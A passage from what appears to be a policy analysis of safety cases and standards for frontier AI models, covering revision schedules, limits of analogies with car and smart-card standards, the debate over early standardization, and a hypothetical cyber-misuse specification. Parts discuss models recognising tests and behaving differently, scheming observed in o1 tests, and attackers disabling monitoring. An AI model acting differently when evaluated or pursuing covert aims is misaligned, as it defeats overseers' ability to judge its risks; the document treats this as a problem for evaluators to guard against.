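They also find faults in how researchers construct the arguments. In the cyber template, the claim about novel attacks leads straight to evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is sufficient. They object to a proposal by Clymer and colleagues to turn successful arguments into hard standards, because a safety case is valuable for fitting a particular system and changing with it. As an alternative, they work through a basic safety argument for two hazards: a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims.

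Some AI researchers reject safety cases altogether. Feakins and colleagues cite one critic, Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a properly made safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That is a fair description of good practice, but the Nimrod team also believed it was producing a proper safety case.

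The argument would be more useful if companies further down the supply chain could rely on it. A card maker can build on the Common Criteria certificate of another company's chip without learning the chip's secrets. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website, or a carmaker that adds a language model to its dashboard, has nothing comparable. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, but that developers do not currently provide one.

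### Revision by date and by event

The intervals in the table were long even for cars. Suppose, for illustration, that the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every six months. In the 41 months between the two versions of ISO 21448, it would grow more than a hundredfold, for example from one hour to nearly three working weeks. Even with annual revisions, it would grow fourfold between versions.

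Frequently revising a whole standard would exhaust its committee and users. The Common Criteria offer a better model, with stable criteria that describe how to evaluate a product and supporting documents that list current attacks. Roberts and Ziosi similarly distinguish between an AI standard, which describes the process, and a more detailed specification, which provides the tests, such as the safety benchmarks of the industry consortium MLCommons.

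For frontier AI, the stable part could require a developer to describe its risk models, justify its proxy tasks and report its results in a standard format. An annex could list the exercises, and a small group of testers could replace them every six months. Whoever writes the annex would in practice decide how strict the standard is, so objectors would need a way to challenge changes. Reports would also need to include the annex's date so that readers know which exercises were used.

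Updating the exercises is not enough if the list of risks is out of date. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, gives the example of OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, when GPT-4 was the company's latest public model. About a year later, tests of OpenAI's o1 model drew attention to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. The framework did not cover scheming, and a six-monthly annex of cyber exercises would not have covered it either.

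Events can also trigger revision. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the safety case includes a margin for improvements expected after release. It allows for a year of better tools and prompts, and for further training that uses more than 10% of the original computing power. The developer must write a new safety case once improvements exceed these margins. This works only if someone measures the improvements, so a fixed revision date is a useful backstop in case the developer fails to notice them.

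### Where the comparison with cars and smart cards breaks down

A robotaxi company can limit its operational design domain to dry streets in Phoenix, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot limit its use in the same way. Pouget and Zuhdi explain that conventional risk standards start from an intended use and its foreseeable misuse, whereas a chatbot may give medical advice in one conversation and conduct a job interview in the next. European regulators have approved many medical devices that contain AI without a standard for the AI, mostly because each device had a narrow purpose and a well-defined set of training data. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop of researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, shows how risk depends on the setting with the example of a robot that spills water. The spill is a nuisance in a laboratory but can cause a serious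 fall in the home of someone who needs care.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that it is often unclear where one company's responsibility ends, because others fine-tune its model and build it into their own products. A developer can partly replace the missing domain by specifying who has access, which tools the model can use and how the company monitors it. These limits disappear if the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then run and modify a copy that nobody can recall.

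The second difference is that frontier AI has no base rate for catastrophic harm. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Engineers can relate such limits to decades of records on pumps and valves. Frontier developers use capability thresholds instead. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds mainly show that harm is possible, and leave out circumstances that determine how likely it is. For example, the same model is more dangerous when hospitals have left a common software flaw unpatched.

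Many developers therefore report marginal risk, the increase over some baseline, but they choose different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. If each release added 10% to the risk of the one before, the risk would more than double after eight releases, even though each increase would look small. UL 4600's leading indicators offer some help. A developer could count attempted attacks that its filters stopped only at the last stage, which are much more frequent than catastrophes. The developer would still have to check that these events predict the harm it is worried about.

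A third difference is deliberate misuse. The vehicle standards deal mainly with accidents, but misuse is the central concern for a model that could help with a cyberattack, so the Common Criteria are the closer precedent. However, their ratings of how much effort an attack takes suit models badly, because once a message has defeated a model's safeguards, anyone can copy it. Barrett and colleagues point out that attackers can also target the assurance process. An attacker who altered the test records or disabled the monitoring software would undermine the safety case without touching the model.

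Unlike a crash helmet, a model may also recognise that it is being tested. Until 2015, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and switched on the full exhaust treatment only then. Engineers had written that deception into the software, and investigators could find it by measuring exhaust gases on the road. A language model could learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. That would undermine both an inability argument, which relies on the model doing its best, and a trustworthiness argument, which relies on it behaving as usual. Testers could make their tests more like real use, train the model to do well on the dangerous task before measuring it, and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release. None of these checks would prove that a sufficiently capable model had not noticed the difference. Capture-the-flag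 cyber exercises are easier to recognise than most tests because of their distinctive format.

There are also few people who can judge a frontier safety case. The Common Criteria rely on licensed laboratories and on certifiers who have worked together for years. NAAIMES has ten members, whose institutes differ greatly in size and experience (UK AISI, 2026). UK AISI reports that they agree evaluations should cover the complete AI system, including its tools and safeguards, rather than the model alone, but that there is no established best practice for doing so. Buhl and colleagues list limited capacity to review safety cases among the main obstacles, though they note that a regulator would have few cases to read because only a handful of companies develop frontier models.

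Frontier developers have a further advantage when they run a model on their own servers. They can change or withdraw it for every user within hours, whereas Cruise had to recall the software of 950 cars and owners of older YubiKeys could not repair them. Developers can also study how people use the model from the first day. If they keep the right records, they could use this field data to correct a safety case much faster than in any of the four older cases.

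### The dispute over standardizing now

Pistillo, who works at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues for early standards. Companies define their capability thresholds loosely and differently, so outsiders cannot check or compare them. He wants standards bodies to agree on a taxonomy of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model must have before it can acquire a dangerous one. Companies would cite the taxonomy in their frameworks, and the standards bodies would update it regularly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, could prepare a first consensus in the meantime.

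*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), a RAND working paper, also supports early work. It notes that the AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models, although no standards exist for the quality of those evaluations. It proposes a dedicated task force to promote robust, reproducible and interoperable evaluations. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's website, adds an economic reason. If different countries' rules relied on the same evaluations, companies could operate across borders at lower cost, and new firms could enter the market more easily.

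Roberts and Ziosi take the opposite view of the traditional standards bodies. They interviewed 50 experts about standards for fairness in language models. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to write, and one interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. Efforts to include more people slowed the work further, because new participants reopened questions the committee had nearly settled. Some large technology companies paid experts to work on standards full-time, while OpenAI and several other frontier developers were largely absent. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that bodies such as ISO should standardize "trailing-edge" matters, such as established problems and management processes. They would leave "leading-edge" testing methods to industry consortia and government institutes, and have the standards bodies form partnerships with them.

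Fairness is unusually hard to standardize. One interviewee noted that a rule of thumb from American discrimination law would be illegal to apply in the United Kingdom. Countries disagree less about whether a model has broken into a server, so the objection about values carries less weight for cyber tests, but the findings on speed and participation still apply. Roberts and Ziosi also do not want to leave the work to consortia alone. Consortia displaced ISO in setting internet standards, but companies had a commercial interest in connecting their networks. They have less reason to agree on strict safety rules without outside pressure.

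Both positions want an industry group to go first, but they differ on whether a taxonomy of dangerous skills is mature enough for a formal standard. Pistillo's taxonomy depends on the claim that a model without a certain skill cannot perform the dangerous action. Suppose a committee decided that a model must be able to write its own attack code before it can break into a company. A model that chose skilfully among attack programs already on the internet could break in despite a low score on the standard test. Developers would need evidence about such shortcuts before relying on the taxonomy, and the taxonomy would be harder to correct once it was part of a full standard.

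Other parts of the subject depend less on new science. Ziosi and colleagues list ten open problems in planning how to manage frontier risks. They attribute five to poor implementation and five to conflicts with established risk management, but none to a lack of scientific consensus. Planning also depends less on testing methods than later stages do, so it is a natural place to start. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) summarises a 2024 plan in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology made a similar distinction. The plan listed terminology, shared testing practices and incident response plans as ready and urgent, and techniques for explaining what happens inside a model as needing more research first.

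Choosing who writes a standard also involves a compromise. Fort rates a group of like-minded governments as quick and expert but low in legitimacy, a global committee as the reverse, and a group that includes both the United States and China as in between. She would have the like-minded group set safety thresholds and open less contested subjects to wider participation. A document written quickly by a few governments could serve as a draft for a global standard if other governments have a real chance to change it.

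### An illustration: a provisional specification for cyber misuse

The following outline is hypothetical, and no standards body has proposed it. It covers one risk, that a model enables people with little training to break into computer systems, and uses only the devices that seem to survive the objections above.

| Part | What it would contain | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Status | A provisional specification that expires after three years; any law that cites it names the edition and the expiry date | PAS |
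| Scope | Who can use the model, with which tools and safeguards; a separate safety case for published weights | Operational design domain |
| Argument | Risk models, proxy tasks, and the reasons for expecting the tasks to predict real attacks; a named manager accepts every defeater that remains unanswered | Cyber template, Assurance 2.0 |
| Results | A limit that the developer fixes before testing; the number of attempts, the tools used and the statistical uncertainty | Registered trials |
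| Development | Decisions about training data and design that affect the risk | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Assessment | An evaluator whom the developer does not choose, with access to failed tests and the right to add unpublished exercises | Common Criteria, with a different way of choosing the laboratory |
| Field data | Indicators attached to claims; reports of false claims go to the regulator and to the group that maintains the annex | UL 4600, EU certification scheme |
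| Annex | Current exercises and known ways of defeating safeguards, revised every six months and dated | Supporting documents of the Common Criteria |
| New safety case | Every 12 months, or when better tools, further training or an incident exceeds the stated margins | Buhl and colleagues |

The specification could describe the evaluator's work, but a law would have to appoint the evaluator, because ISO does not allow its standards to require outside certification. The law would also have to give somebody the power to delay a release.

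Suppose a developer sets its limit at 40%, the rate at which cybersecurity apprentices completed the exercises' main task without AI in an earlier trial. Five of 30 novices then complete the task using the developer's model. With so small a trial, the true success rate could be as high as about 32%, which is still under the limit, so the claim holds and the model goes on sale. Four months later, somebody publishes free software that lets the model control several attack programs at once. This improvement exceeds the margin the developer allowed for better tools, so it must repeat the trial. This time 11 of 30 novices succeed. The measured rate of 37% is still under the limit, but the true rate could be as high as about 53%, so the developer can no longer support its claim. It has to run a larger trial, restrict access, or make a new argument that its safeguards stop novices from getting this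 help.

The apprentices' 40% is a convenient limit because someone has measured it, but no accident data connect it with an acceptable amount of harm. The developer might prefer 60%, and an evaluator could object only that it had given poor reasons. A regulator could make the results comparable by imposing one limit on every company, but it would also have to choose that limit by judgement.
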